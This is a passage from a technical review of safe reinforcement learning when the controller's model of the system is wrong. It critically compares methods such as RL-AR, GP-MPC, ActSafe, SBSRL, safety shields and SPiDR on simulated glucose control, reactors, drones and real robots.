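RL-AR applies a weighted average of two actions, one from an MPC and one from SAC. The MPC's estimated model never changes, while SAC learns from the true system. A small neural network, which Tian and colleagues call the focus module, sets the MPC's weight $\beta(s)$ in each state.

Before reinforcement learning starts, the network is trained to give the MPC's action a weight of at least 0.999 in every state. At a weight of 0.999, if the MPC proposes two units of insulin and SAC proposes six, the patient receives 2.004 units. At 0.5, the patient would receive four. The network has a separate weight for each action, so in BiGlucose it can follow the MPC on insulin and SAC on glucagon.

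The weight changes according to SAC's critic, a network $Q(s, a)$ that estimates the future return after action $a$ in state $s$. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because learned estimates tend to be too high. RL-AR samples a batch $\mathcal{B}$ of past states from its memory and adjusts the focus module's parameters $\psi$ to increase

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|} \sum_{s \in \mathcal{B}} \min_{i=1,2} Q_i\big(s,\; \beta_\psi(s)\, a_{\text{MPC}} + (1 - \beta_\psi(s))\, a_{\text{SAC}}\big).$$

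With a single action, the derivative of each term with respect to the weight is $(a_{\text{MPC}} - a_{\text{SAC}})\,\partial Q/\partial a$. Suppose the critic estimates that one more unit of insulin would raise the return by 0.5. If MPC proposes two units and SAC proposes six, the derivative is $(2 - 6) \times 0.5 = -2$, so the weight falls and the dose moves towards SAC's proposal. The focus module's learning rate is a sixtieth of the SAC policy's, which helps keep the weight from falling too quickly.

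Tian and colleagues prove that such updates never lower the expected return, at least when the system has few enough states to list in a table. But the proof requires a critic trained on the assumption that the mixed policy will choose all later actions, while the published algorithm trains its critic as ordinary SAC does, on the assumption that SAC alone will choose them. These assumptions differ most at the start, when the MPC chooses nearly all the actions. In practice the return did not rise at every update, which Tian and colleagues attribute to neural networks.

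They also bound how far RL-AR's return can be from the MPC's. The bound is proportional to both $1 - \beta(s)$ and the number of states, which is infinite in all four systems. A simpler, practical reason to expect early safety is that, at a weight of 0.999, SAC can change the dose by only a thousandth of the difference between the two proposals. Its random exploration shrinks by the same factor, so the first data contain little besides the MPC's behavior.

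None of the four main systems has an obstacle in the middle of its safe region. In systems that do, averaging the actions of an MPC and a learner could cause collisions. If the MPC steers left around a tree and the learner steers right, an equal mixture drives into the tree.

The method takes an average of 0.037 seconds per step on a laptop. This is clearly fast enough for real-time control of the glucose systems, where a step lasts ten minutes, but in Cart Pole each step takes 0.0206 seconds to compute and lasts only 0.02 seconds, so the controller would slowly fall behind. Tian and colleagues nevertheless write that the method is fast enough for every system. The computing time includes the network updates, which a real controller could run separately.

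### Ignoring the model

The table shows the number of failures in the first 100 training episodes, averaged over five seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets. Residual policy learning (RPL) adds a learned correction to the MPC's action. SEditor trains one network to earn reward and a second to change the first network's actions when they look unsafe.

| | RL-AR | MPC | RPL | SAC | CPO | SEditor |
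|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the estimated model | mixes MPC's action with SAC's | plans with it | corrects MPC's action | none | none | none |
| Glucose | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 7.8 (6.4) | 19.0 (15.2) | 8.0 (2.1) | 6.8 (1.7) |
| BiGlucose | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 5.6 (3.9) | 59.4 (31.1) | 72.4 (6.7) | 74.6 (8.4) |
| CSTR | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 3.6 (1.5) | 99.2 (0.4) | 100.0 (0.0) | 97.2 (5.6) |
| Cart Pole | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 3.6 (2.2) | 93.6 (7.3) | 21.8 (3.7) | 17.4 (10.6) |

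The safe learning methods CPO and SEditor were clearly safer than SAC only in Cart Pole. They also had fewer failures in Glucose, though SAC's results there varied widely between seeds. In BiGlucose they failed more often than SAC on average, and in the reactor all three methods failed in almost every episode. Such failures are expected from methods that learn the safety limits by violating them. In BiGlucose, feedback is also delayed, since a failure may result from a dose given hours earlier.

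RPL is the most informative competitor because it starts from the same MPC as RL-AR. It failed in 4% to 8% of episodes. Tian and colleagues attribute the failures to its correction, which can move the action far from the MPC's. That is plausible, but RL-AR's learner also begins with a thousandth of the influence and gains more only gradually. The comparison does not include an RPL with an equally small and slow correction, which might not have failed either.

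### Practising on the model

In the first test, SAC, CPO and SEditor had no access to the estimated model. Tian and colleagues therefore ran them again after training them in the estimated model as if it were the true system. This training reduced their failures, but they all still failed on the true system, except SEditor in Glucose.

A learner that practises on a wrong model learns to respect the limits in that model, which may not keep it within the limits in the true system. The Glucose model underestimates the total effect of a dose by a quarter, so a policy that gives the right amount in the model tends to give too much to the true patient. The MPC has the same wrong model, but it replans from each glucose reading and searches for a plan that respects the limits, while SAC relies on a policy it learned in advance. SAC also keeps exploring at random on the true system, and these random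 doses can be unsafe even after practice on the model.

Tian and colleagues conclude that pretraining on an estimated model is not an effective way to achieve safety. Their result supports this only for a single fixed model. They did not test the common alternative of pretraining on many versions of the model with randomly varied parameters, which forces the policy to work for all of them.

### RL-AR against plain MPC

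Plain MPC never failed either, so the main tests give no evidence that RL-AR is safer than the controller it starts from. Tian and colleagues claim only that it is as safe. The two methods differ in the returns they achieve.

Tian and colleagues compared the final policies of RL-AR, SAC and MPC with exploration switched off. RL-AR reached the target faster than MPC, oscillated less and stayed closer to the target afterwards. It also had a higher return than SAC on three systems and a similar one on Cart Pole. In an additional test on Acrobot, RL-AR swung the links up in its first episode, never failed, and ended with about the same return as SAC, which failed many times during training.

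Part of RL-AR's advantage over MPC may come from a weak baseline. An MPC with a fixed wrong model often settles slightly off target, like the drone with the wrong mass in an earlier example. The standard remedy is offset-free MPC, which estimates the persistent error from recent measurements and corrects for it. A comparison with offset-free MPC would have been a harder test of whether RL-AR needs a neural network to improve on the model.

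RL-AR's higher return than SAC's is surprising given the paper's convergence proof, which shows that if SAC reaches the unique best policy, the weight on the MPC goes to zero and RL-AR becomes that policy. If both methods had reached it, their returns would have been equal, so SAC on its own must have stopped at a worse policy on three systems, perhaps because it started from worse data. Tian and colleagues assume that the SAC half of RL-AR reaches the optimum. They cite a proof by Haarnoja and colleagues, which covers a version of SAC that uses tables instead of neural networks.

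RL-AR's return did not always improve smoothly. In a few early episodes in the reactor and Cart Pole, it was lower than the MPC's would have been. In Glucose, the return improved less steadily with a single weight for all states than with one that varied by state, although both kinds of weight reached zero after about the same number of steps.

When the weight is zero, SAC acts alone and no planner checks its actions against the limits. Its only protection is what it has learned, and if RL-AR has never failed, its memory contains no example of the large penalty for crossing a limit. This may not matter much in Glucose and Cart Pole, because the ordinary reward already gets worse as glucose falls or the pole tilts. In the reactor, the ordinary reward depends only on product concentration, so the critic could rate a policy highly even if it heated the tank towards 200 °C. RL-AR didn't fail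 in the reactor during the first 100 episodes, but keeping a safety filter after the weight reaches zero would be a sensible precaution.

Tian and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that the estimated model must be accurate enough to produce a workable MPC. When they made the Glucose model much worse, the MPC caused failures before the learner could take over.

### Planning with a model that improves

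RL-AR keeps its inaccurate model and learns a policy to replace the planner, but a controller can instead correct the model and keep planning. Yuan and colleagues tested the second approach in safe-control-gym with GP-MPC, an MPC that uses a Gaussian process to correct its model from data and tightens the limits where the correction is uncertain. Its initial model used the parameters "overestimated by 150%" mentioned earlier.

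GP-MPC learned to move the cart-pole almost exactly as a standard linear controller with the correct parameters did. Before it had any data, it tracked its target about as well as PPO and SAC did after roughly 1,000 seconds of simulated experience. It reached its best performance with at most a tenth of the data they used. PPO and SAC eventually did about as well as GP-MPC on the cart-pole. With much more data, PPO also matched GP-MPC at flying the two-dimensional drone along a path.

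Yuan and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to GP-MPC's reasonable starting model, and another of their results supports this. The linear controller also stabilised the cart-pole with the wrong parameters and no learning. As in Tian and colleagues' test, the model was wrong but still good enough for a fixed controller to work.

They also measured the share of time that each method spent outside the cart-pole's limits after different amounts of training:

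- GP-MPC and a safety filter that learned to correct the same wrong model needed far less data than the other methods to reduce their violations.
- PPO with a safety layer, a network that learns beforehand how actions affect the limits and then adjusts unsafe ones, reached a similar level after much more training.
- Plain PPO improved but never matched GP-MPC or the learned filter.

In a harder test, the drone had to follow a path that went outside its safety limits, so it could not track the path perfectly and stay safe. GP-MPC gave up some tracking accuracy to stay within the limits, while PPO with the safety layer had difficulty tracking the path while staying within them.

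The final comparisons varied the pole's length and added noise to the pushes. The controllers with a model handled changes in pole length better than PPO did, though PPO improved when trained on poles of random length. A learner trained against an adversary performed well under noise but less well when the pole's length changed. GP-MPC may have performed worse under noise because it chose actions less often to save computing time.

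GP-MPC corrects its model with whatever data its ordinary control produces. ActSafe also chooses which data to collect. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, designed it to explore first and earn reward later. In the first phase it looks for the policy that will teach it most about the system, among those that satisfy the cost budget $d$ under every model that the data still allow:

$$\max_{f \in \mathcal{Q}_n} J_c(\pi, f) \le d.$$

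Here $\mathcal{Q}_n$ is the set of plausible models after $n$ episodes and $J_c(\pi, f)$ is the expected cost of policy $\pi$ if model $f$ is correct. Suppose a pendulum must not turn faster than 6 radians per second, and three plausible models predict top speeds of 5.2, 5.6 and 6.3 for a plan. The average prediction is 5.7, so a planner that uses only the average accepts the plan. ActSafe rejects it because one model predicts a violation.

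In ten episodes on a pendulum with this speed limit, and on a cart-pole with a limit on the cart's position, ActSafe never exceeded the limit. A version that planned with the average model did exceed it, as did OPAX, an exploration method without safety constraints. ActSafe's caution made its final return lower than that of the other two. Its safety guarantee requires at least one policy known to be safe at the start. The software checks only a sample of the plausible models, so the guarantee does not strictly cover these runs.

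Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built the sampling into the theory. Their method, SBSRL, draws $M$ models from a Gaussian process and requires a policy to meet a slightly tightened budget under each one. If one of the samples is close enough to the true system, the policy is safe on the true system too. To have such a sample with probability $1 - \delta$, they need

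$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log\!\big(1 - e^{-d_x (B^2/2 + \phi)}\big)},$$

where $d_x$ is the number of state variables, $B$ bounds the size and irregularity of the model error, and $\phi$ increases as the sample has to be closer.

If $B^2/2 + \phi$ is 5 and $\delta$ is 0.05, a system with two state variables needs about 66,000 samples, and one with four needs about 1.5 billion. Vignola and colleagues observe that far fewer are enough in practice, but with fewer samples the evidence for safety comes from the experiments and not from the theorem.

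ActSafe spends a fixed number of episodes on exploration, whereas SBSRL always tries to earn reward but must choose a policy from which it will learn at least a set amount. On the pendulum, SBSRL reached a good policy sooner than ActSafe did with either three or five exploration episodes. Over five seeds on the pendulum and cart-pole, SBSRL stayed safe in every episode and came close to the best possible return, while a version that checked only the average model broke the limits on both.

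Vignola and colleagues then tested a neural-network version on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a stack of tyres. After training on recorded drives, it improved on its starting policy without breaking the safety constraint. A version that averaged its cost estimates had higher-cost collisions. This is rare evidence from real hardware, but it comes from only three seeds.

SBSRL has two acknowledged limitations that matter for a single-life system. It learns in episodes, so someone has to put the car back at the start each time, which is impossible with a patient. It also limits the expected total cost, which is weaker than a limit on every state.

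### Checking actions with the model

*Safety Filtering While Training* compares PPO with and without a safety filter during training, on a simulated drone that had five seconds to fly a figure of eight. The drone's position limits were 5% smaller than the path, so PPO had an incentive to cross them.

The filtered learners also received a penalty of $\alpha$ times the squared size of each correction, and they started each episode from a state that the filter could keep safe. The second column below is for a PPO learner that instead received a penalty of 0.1 for each violation.

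| | PPO alone | PPO with violation penalty | Filtered PPO, $\alpha = 1$ | Filtered PPO, $\alpha = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps in violation | 82.8% | 67.0% | 0.22% | 0.22% |
| Final return with the filter on | 200.2 | 210.3 | 214.1 | 210.7 |
| Final return with the filter off | 222.1 | 222.2 | 31.2 | 210.7 |
| Computing time per training step | 2.3 ms | 2.8 ms | 11.6 ms | 13.5 ms |

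Filtered learners violated the limits far less often than unfiltered ones. Even with the best violation penalty, PPO was outside the limits for two thirds of its training. It is much less certain that filtered learners also achieve a higher final return, because the best one beat the best unfiltered learner by only 2%, and both had standard deviations of about 14 points.

The filter did not remove every violation. It treats the limits as soft, so it may cross one, for a penalty, when it can't find an action that satisfies them all. At a violation rate of 0.22%, the drone is outside its limits for about one step every two flights, so it would not pass a strict single-life test.

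With a small correction penalty, the learner came to depend on the filter. Its return fell from 214.1 to 31.2 when the researchers switched the filter off. A penalty ten times as large prevented this drop on average, although all the learners still broke some limits without the filter.

Filtering also made learning more efficient. Learners that combined filtering with safe starts reached 80% of their final return ten times faster than learners with standard training. That matters more on a real drone, where each flight takes time and carries risk, than in a simulator, where the filter makes each step about five times slower.

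The filter's model was very accurate in this test, so the result shows what a filter can do with a good model. A second experiment used a simpler linear model, randomly varied dynamics and added noise. The filtered learners' violations rose to between 2.7% and 11.9% of training steps, depending on the correction penalty, while two unfiltered learners had violations in 14.3% and 47.7% of steps. The filter still helped, but much less than in the first test. The drone's task and limits also changed, so the model's error may explain only part of the difference.

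The best filtered policy from the second experiment then flew a real drone five times with the filter on and averaged a return of 316.1 out of a possible 375. The better of the two unfiltered policies averaged 311.7 with the same filter.

### A filter that learns its model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* uses a safety filter, or shield, that learns its model from data. The learner trains inside this model, where its mistakes are harmless. On the true system, a backup controller takes over whenever the shield rejects an action.

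The paper compares this method with CPO and PPO-Lag, the Lagrangian version of PPO, and with two other shields that use the exact equations. The table gives the return and the probability of staying safe at the end of training, averaged over five runs. The exact-model column shows results for DMPS, the newer of those two shields.

| Task | Learned model | Exact model | CPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
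| Balance a pole on a cart | 200.0, 100% | 200.0, 100% | 200.0, 100% | 188.0, 91% |
| Balance it at a target speed | 30.7, 100% | 65.1, 100% | 152.0, 98% | 171.0, 81% |
| Drive up a hill without hitting a wall | 91.3, 100% | 81.2, 100% | −30.4, 99.5% | 73.2, 88% |
| Follow a road under a speed limit | 23.0, 100% | 22.8, 100% | 22.9, 97% | 22.9, 0% |

The return lost to caution varies widely between tasks. At the target speed, the shielded learner earned only a fifth of CPO's return, and CPO stayed safe 98% of the time. On the road, the shielded learner lost no return. It earned slightly more than PPO-Lag, which always broke the speed limit.

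The paper reports that its method had the highest return of the always-safe methods on seven of ten tasks. Two of the seven are ties, and on most of the other five the standard errors overlap with those of a competing shield. A fairer summary is that the learned model did about as well as the exact one on most tasks. That is still a good result, especially since the researchers removed noise and disturbances for the competing shields, which can't handle them.

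One of the ties shows the limits of counting safe episodes. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forward, the shield replaced the learner's action at every step. The method was perfectly safe, but the backup controller earned all 1,000 of its points, which were for staying upright.

These safety figures also cover only the end of training, so they leave out the violations that occurred before the model was well calibrated. A rough prior model might be most useful in those first episodes.

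### Unequal access to the model

The comparisons gave their methods different amounts of knowledge about the true system, and this affects what their results can show.

| Comparison | What the model-based methods received | What the model-free methods received |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, first test | wrong equations | nothing |
| Tian and colleagues, second test | wrong equations | practice in the wrong model |
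| Yuan and colleagues | wrong equations | nothing; one PPO practised on random pole lengths |
| *Safety Filtering While Training* | accurate equations | nothing in training, the filter at the final test |
| Recovery-based shielding | a backup controller and its safe region; exact equations for two shields | nothing |
| ActSafe, camera tasks | 200,000 steps of free practice | the same free practice |

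The difference in the first row could come from a better algorithm or from better information. SAC had to learn from failures what the MPC was given as equations, so its 99 failures in the reactor mostly reflect the value of having a model. Tian and colleagues' second test is much fairer, though access to the model was still unequal. The MPC could use the equations at every step, while SAC, CPO and SEditor could only learn from the model in advance. A stronger competitor would train on the model and then use it to filter its actions on the true system, but none of the six methods does both.

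A method can also use knowledge of the dynamics through a component that does not look like a model. The recovery-based method "does not require full knowledge" of the dynamics, but it needs a backup controller and a region where that controller is safe. For Hopper, the researchers designed the controller by linearising the simulator's own dynamics. An engineer with only a rough model would have to use that instead, and the safe region could then be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison with CPO and PPO-Lag is not directly fair.

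In ActSafe's camera tasks, where the robot learned from images, every method first practiced on the true system for 200,000 steps, or 200 full episodes, in which harm did not count. ActSafe then exceeded the cost budget much less than its competitors, with a slightly lower return than LAMBDA, an earlier model-based method. The comparison is fair because all the methods had the same practice, but that practice makes it far from the single-life setting.

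Another experiment by As and colleagues comes closer to the two-simulator test. They trained ActSafe for 300,000 steps on one version of a navigation task, then changed the robot's motor gearing and the floor's damping and let it continue learning. Full ActSafe adapted safely, but versions without its constraint-handling optimiser or its caution about the model did not always. This caution sometimes reduced the return.

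Comparing two versions of the same method avoids most of the problem of access. Vignola and colleagues replaced the check on every sampled model with a check on the average, and kept the data, prior knowledge and kind of model the same. The violations that followed are good evidence that a planner needs to allow for its model's uncertainty. Tian and colleagues' plain MPC provides a similar test of RL-AR, because it uses the same MPC and the same wrong model without the learning. Both methods had zero failures.

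## Whether safety survives a change of system after training

Most learners in the comparisons so far worked on the true system from early on, and the tester counted the harm they did while learning. In another kind of test, the agent trains freely in one simulator, which confines that harm to the simulator. It then moves to a system with different dynamics, where the tester counts violations. In most of these tests, the policy no longer changes after the move.

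Learning on the true system from the first step represents a controller that learns about one patient during treatment. A manufacturer that develops a controller in simulation and sells the same version to thousands of people is an example of training before moving to the true system, as is a laboratory that trains a robot in a simulator before running the real one. A fixed policy no longer explores or learns, so if it was safe in training and breaks limits after the move, the change of system is the likely cause.

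### From one patient to the next

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Minjae Kwon, Josephine Lamp and Lu Feng run this test on virtual diabetes patients. Their simulator is from the UVA/Padova family and has up to 18 state variables, six more than BiGlucose. It covers type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump and type 2 with and without one. In type 2 diabetes, the body still makes some insulin but responds weakly to it. The 30 virtual patients are ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults, who differ in weight, insulin sensitivity and other traits that the agent cannot observe.

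Every five minutes, the agent can recommend a dose of insulin and a meal to the simulated patient, while any background insulin continues at a fixed rate. The patient always follows these recommendations unless a built-in rule forbids it. For example, the patient refuses insulin when glucose is below 70 mg/dL and refuses a second dose within an hour. These rules apply to every method, so even the "unshielded" results below include a simple safety filter.

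Kwon and colleagues trained eight safe learning algorithms, all based on the CMDP. For each combination of diabetes type and age group, they trained each algorithm on one patient, then tested the resulting policy on the other nine patients in that group for seven simulated days without further learning. The table shows the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and Kovatchev's risk index, where lower is better.

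| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk, training patient | Risk, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
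| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

PCPO never learned the task, so its time in range had little room to fall. For the other seven algorithms, time in range fell by an average of 10.4 percentage points, or about two and a half hours a day. All seven met the paper's example targets of more than 80% time in range and a risk index below 5 on the training patient, but none met either target on the new patients. The choice of algorithm mattered less than the change of patient, since only 3.6 points separate the best and worst of the seven on new patients.

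Mismatch may not explain the whole drop, because some patients are harder to control than others. A policy trained on a difficult patient might also reach only 76% on that patient. Training a separate policy on each new patient would show how much of the loss comes from switching patients. A policy trained on several patients instead of one might also have lost less. Time in range treats high and low glucose alike, so a doctor can't tell from the drop how much of the added danger came from too much insulin.

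### A shield that adapts to the patient

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, a safety filter that works with the finished policy and needs no retraining. It predicts glucose with a neural model made of $K$ components. Each component predicts a course of glucose changes, and the model adds them up using weights $w$ that it fits to the patient's own recent readings:

$$w^* = \arg\min_w \; \|Gw - y\|^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2.$$

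Each column of $G$ contains one component's predictions for past periods, and $y$ contains the actual changes. This is the ridge regression that Zhou and colleagues use for the cart-pole, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights.

If a model has one component, and that component predicts a drop of 20 mg/dL when the patient's glucose drops by 35, the fitted weight is $20 \times 35 / (20^2 + \lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0$ the weight is 1.75, so the next time the component predicts 20, the model predicts 35. With $\lambda = 100$ the weight is 1.4 and the prediction is 28, because the penalty keeps a single observation from fully determining the weight. After ten such observations the prediction rises to about 34. Fitting a few weights takes much less data than re-estimating every parameter of a physiological model.

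The shield's behaviour depends on the current glucose level:

- Below 60 mg/dL, it recommends carbohydrate and blocks insulin without consulting the model.
- From 60 to 80, it leaves the policy alone, because small prediction errors in this range caused repeated, unnecessary corrections.
- From 80 upwards, it takes the policy's most likely insulin doses, combines each with every possible meal size, and predicts the result. It then lowers the probability of any combination that would take glucose below 80 or above an upper threshold.

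The threshold of 80 leaves a margin of 10 above the clinical limit of 70. Kwon and colleagues prove that if the model overestimates glucose by at most 10 throughout the prediction period, with probability $1 - \alpha$, then any action the shield permits keeps glucose above 70 with at least that probability. The software is less strict than the theorem requires, because it makes dangerous actions less likely but does not exclude them, and it checks no predictions between 60 and 80.

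The next table shows time in range for the shielded policy on the new patients, and the gain in percentage points over the same policy without the shield.

| Algorithm | Type 1, pump | Type 2, pump | Type 2, no pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 85.6% (+8.1) | 93.0% (+14.2) | 81.8% (+4.5) |
| CPO | 85.5% (+4.7) | 95.1% (+13.5) | 80.0% (+5.2) |
| CRPO | 83.8% (+7.8) | 86.5% (+8.0) | 85.6% (+11.8) |
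| PCPO | 35.1% (−0.1) | 43.6% (+2.0) | 45.1% (+2.9) |

The 13–14% gains that the abstract reports for PPO-Lag and CPO come only from type 2 patients with a pump. Averaged over the three patient groups, the gains are 8.9 points for PPO-Lag and 7.8 for CPO. For type 1 patients, the paper gives an average gain of 6.08 points, which is close to the average for the six algorithms that improved, but the average over all eight is 4.5 points.

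The gains are still large enough to matter, and the risk index fell in nearly every case. But among type 2 patients without a pump, glucose became more variable with three of the algorithms, including PPO-Lag. The shield can't make up for a bad policy, because it only chooses among the actions the policy proposes. A simpler shield with fixed rules sometimes did better with PCPO, but with good policies it often made control worse, because it corrected high glucose too aggressively, caused low glucose, and then recommended food.

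The predictive model learned from data generated by the same simulator that produced the test patients, so its training data covered the right kind of physiology. A model used on real patients would lack this advantage. Its average error over two hours was only 2.8 mg/dL. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the shield handles only differences it can infer from recent readings, and that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate its forecasts. They have tested it only in simulation and warn against relying on it too heavily.

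### Training for the worst system in a set

A designer can also prepare the policy during training for systems it might meet later. Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, define a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible models and look for the policy with the best worst case:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t u_t\Big] \ge d.$$

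Here $u$ is a utility, such as remaining battery charge, that must stay above a threshold $d$. It replaces a cost that must stay below a budget. ActSafe has a similar worst-case constraint over its plausible models, but this formula also uses the worst case for the reward.

The worst model need not be the same in both places. For a search drone, a headwind on the way out might reduce the area it covers most, while a headwind on the way back might be most likely to drain its battery. The algorithm, robust constrained policy optimisation, therefore searches twice in every update:

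1. It finds the model in $\mathcal{P}$ that gives the current policy the lowest reward, and improves the policy under that model. A limit $\delta$ on the size of the change keeps the new policy close to the old one.
2. It finds the model that gives the current policy the lowest utility, and makes the smallest further change to the policy that should satisfy the constraint under that model.

Sun and colleagues prove bounds on how far each update can violate the constraint and how much it can lower the worst-case reward. The bounds tighten as $\delta$ shrinks, but they are very loose. With the discount factor of 0.995 from their robot test and just two possible actions, the bound on the violation exceeds the largest possible total utility unless $\delta$ is below about $10^{-10}$. The evidence for the method therefore comes mainly from its tests.

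Three of the tests are small problems with finitely many states, each run five times. On a gambling problem and on Frozen-Lake, a grid-world task, only the robust constrained method satisfied the constraint throughout training. A version of PCPO that ignored mismatch and a robust method with no constraint violated it on both problems. On the third problem, a chain of states, all three methods satisfied the constraint, but PCPO settled on a worse policy. In the fourth test, Sun and colleagues added random noise to a simulated robot task. The robust constrained method earned much more reward than CPO and PCPO, and its final policy satisfied the constraint. The result might have been different if the simulation had used the wrong mass for the robot instead of random noise.

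The guarantee covers only systems in $\mathcal{P}$. If the designer makes this set too small, it may exclude the real system, and if it is too large, there may be no useful policy that satisfies the constraint under every model in it.

### Penalising disagreement between simulators

Roboticists more often use domain randomisation, which trains one policy in many simulators with randomly drawn parameters. Applied to a CMDP, it requires the cost to stay within budget on average over the simulators. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a policy meeting this requirement can still exceed the budget in reality, even when every simulator is close to the real system. Suppose an action leads to a rewarding but costly state with probability 0.6 in every simulator and 0.7 in reality, and the budget allows exactly 0.6. The learner takes that action because it earns the most, which uses the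 whole budget in simulation and leaves no margin for model error, so the policy exceeds the budget in reality.

Their method, SPiDR, keeps domain randomisation but adds a penalty to the cost wherever the simulators disagree. At each step, $n$ simulators predict the next state from the same state and action, and the learner trains on

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda \sum_j \operatorname{Var}(s'_{1,j}, \dots, s'_{n,j}),$$

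where $s'_{i,j}$ is simulator $i$'s prediction for state variable $j$. If three simulators predict speeds of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.7 m/s and agree on everything else, the variance is 0.087. With $\lambda = 10$, the step has an extra cost of 0.87, nearly as much as an unsafe step with a cost of 1. The policy learns to avoid such states, and because the penalty differs between states, it can still act boldly where the simulators agree.

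As and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty makes the policy safe on the real system. The required penalty depends on the distance between the simulators and reality, which nobody knows before the policy is transferred, so the method uses disagreement among the simulators instead. Disagreement does not reveal an error that all the simulators share. If none of them includes friction, for example, they may agree perfectly and all be wrong. As and colleagues exclude this case from their theory by assuming that the real system is close to the mixture of simulators.

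In five simulated tasks, four from the Real-World RL suite and one from Safety Gym, policies trained on one range of parameters and were tested on another. The cart-pole policy, for instance, trained with a fixed pole length and was tested with longer and shorter poles. The sixth task had a structural mismatch, with a race car policy trained on a simple steering model and tested in a simulator that included tyre forces and more detailed motor dynamics. SPiDR stayed within the cost limit on all six tasks, while ordinary domain randomisation exceeded it on all of them. RAMU, an earlier robust method, did about as well as SPiDR on the four Real-World RL tasks but much worse on the race car.

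On the race car, As and colleagues widened the randomisation range of a throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policy still broke the limit in the test. This is evidence against the idea that pretraining on more varied models would have made Tian and colleagues' learners safe.

### From simulated mismatch to real violations

As and colleagues also moved policies from simulation to two real robots. A remote-controlled car had to reach a goal without leaving its arena or hitting obstacles, and faster collisions had a higher cost. A Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, had to follow walking and turning commands. Its cost was 1 at every step when any joint entered the outer quarter of its range on either side, where the legs can strike each other. They trained five policies with different seeds, then ran each one five times on the car or ten times on the Go1.

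Domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both robots. SPiDR met the limit both in simulation and on the robots. On the car, SPiDR also earned a higher return, because the less cautious policies drove so fast that they overshot the goal. On the Go1, the return of both methods fell by a similar amount between simulation and the robot, so SPiDR's extra safety reduced performance little. The pattern on the Go1 was the same with PPO in place of SAC.

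For the car, As and colleagues trained in simulation with smaller cost budgets of 7.5 and 0. The real cost fell but stayed above the limit. With a budget of 0, the learner did not reach a safe policy even in simulation.

One important qualification to the comparison is that SPiDR, which is meant to be safe when first run on the real system, needs a value for $\lambda$. In simulation, As and colleagues estimate its rough size. They then start on the robot with the largest candidate and lower it until the real cost approaches the budget. This order is sensible because the most cautious policy runs first, but someone must still guess a large enough starting value, and the later, less cautious policies are tuned partly through real trials.

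The race car gives the best check on how well simulated mismatch predicts real violations, because the same task exists in simulation and on a real car. Domain randomisation failed when moved from the simple simulator to the detailed one, and again on the real car, while SPiDR passed both tests. The simulated change of system therefore correctly predicted which of the two methods would be safe on the real car, but the constraint cost in the training simulator did not.

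RAMU was safe on the simulated walking and running tasks, but when it controlled the real Go1, the robot followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. These results are not directly comparable, because the robots and tasks were different and RAMU had trained in a single simulator without randomisation. Still, they show that staying safe under one simulated mismatch does not guarantee staying safe under the real one. Two robots and a few methods are also too few to show whether twice as much simulated cost means twice as much real harm.

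The robot results also don't carry over easily to the other systems in these tests. A joint angle is easy to measure, which is partly why As and colleagues chose it. A glucose controller has to estimate danger from a sensor reading and an amount of insulin that has yet to act and can't be observed, and nobody can run the controller ten times on a patient to find the right $\lambda$.

### When learning continues after the move

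A policy that keeps learning could adapt to the new system but may do harm while adapting. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) uses two agents. A guide first learns to move around safely in a simulator, without any task. A student then learns the task in the new system with the guide's help.

To prepare the guide for unknown dynamics, they disturb its actions during training. In one version the simulator executes

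$$a = (1 - \alpha)\,\pi(s) + \alpha\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Another version replaces the noise with an adversary that tries to cause as much cost as possible. A robot that has learned to stay safe when its motors misbehave might also stay safe when its mass is wrong.

Zubia and colleagues tested the guides on three obstacle courses built with Safety-Gymnasium, using 64 combinations of mass and friction from 0.5 to 1.5 times the training values. On the simplest course, the worst-case cost was 805 for a guide trained without noise and 3.2 for one trained with $\alpha = 0.29$. On the hardest course, the worst-case cost was 537 without noise and 859 with $\alpha = 0.29$, and the best setting was $\alpha = 0.12$. They trained only one set of guides and warn that the results can't show which $\alpha$ is best.

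The most dangerous combination in their charts was a heavy robot on a slippery floor, presumably because such a robot is slow to stop or turn. Haroon and colleagues found that extra mass had the opposite effect on the pendulum and the cart-pole, so a tester has to try errors in both directions on each system.

For the full transfer on the second course, Zubia and colleagues used 1.5 times the mass and half the friction. The student with the noise-trained guide avoided almost all of the early excess cost of a student that learned from scratch, and did better than a student with an ordinary guide. Another guide had low costs across the whole grid, but its student did very badly at some combinations. A safe guide can therefore be a poor teacher, as one that stood still would be.

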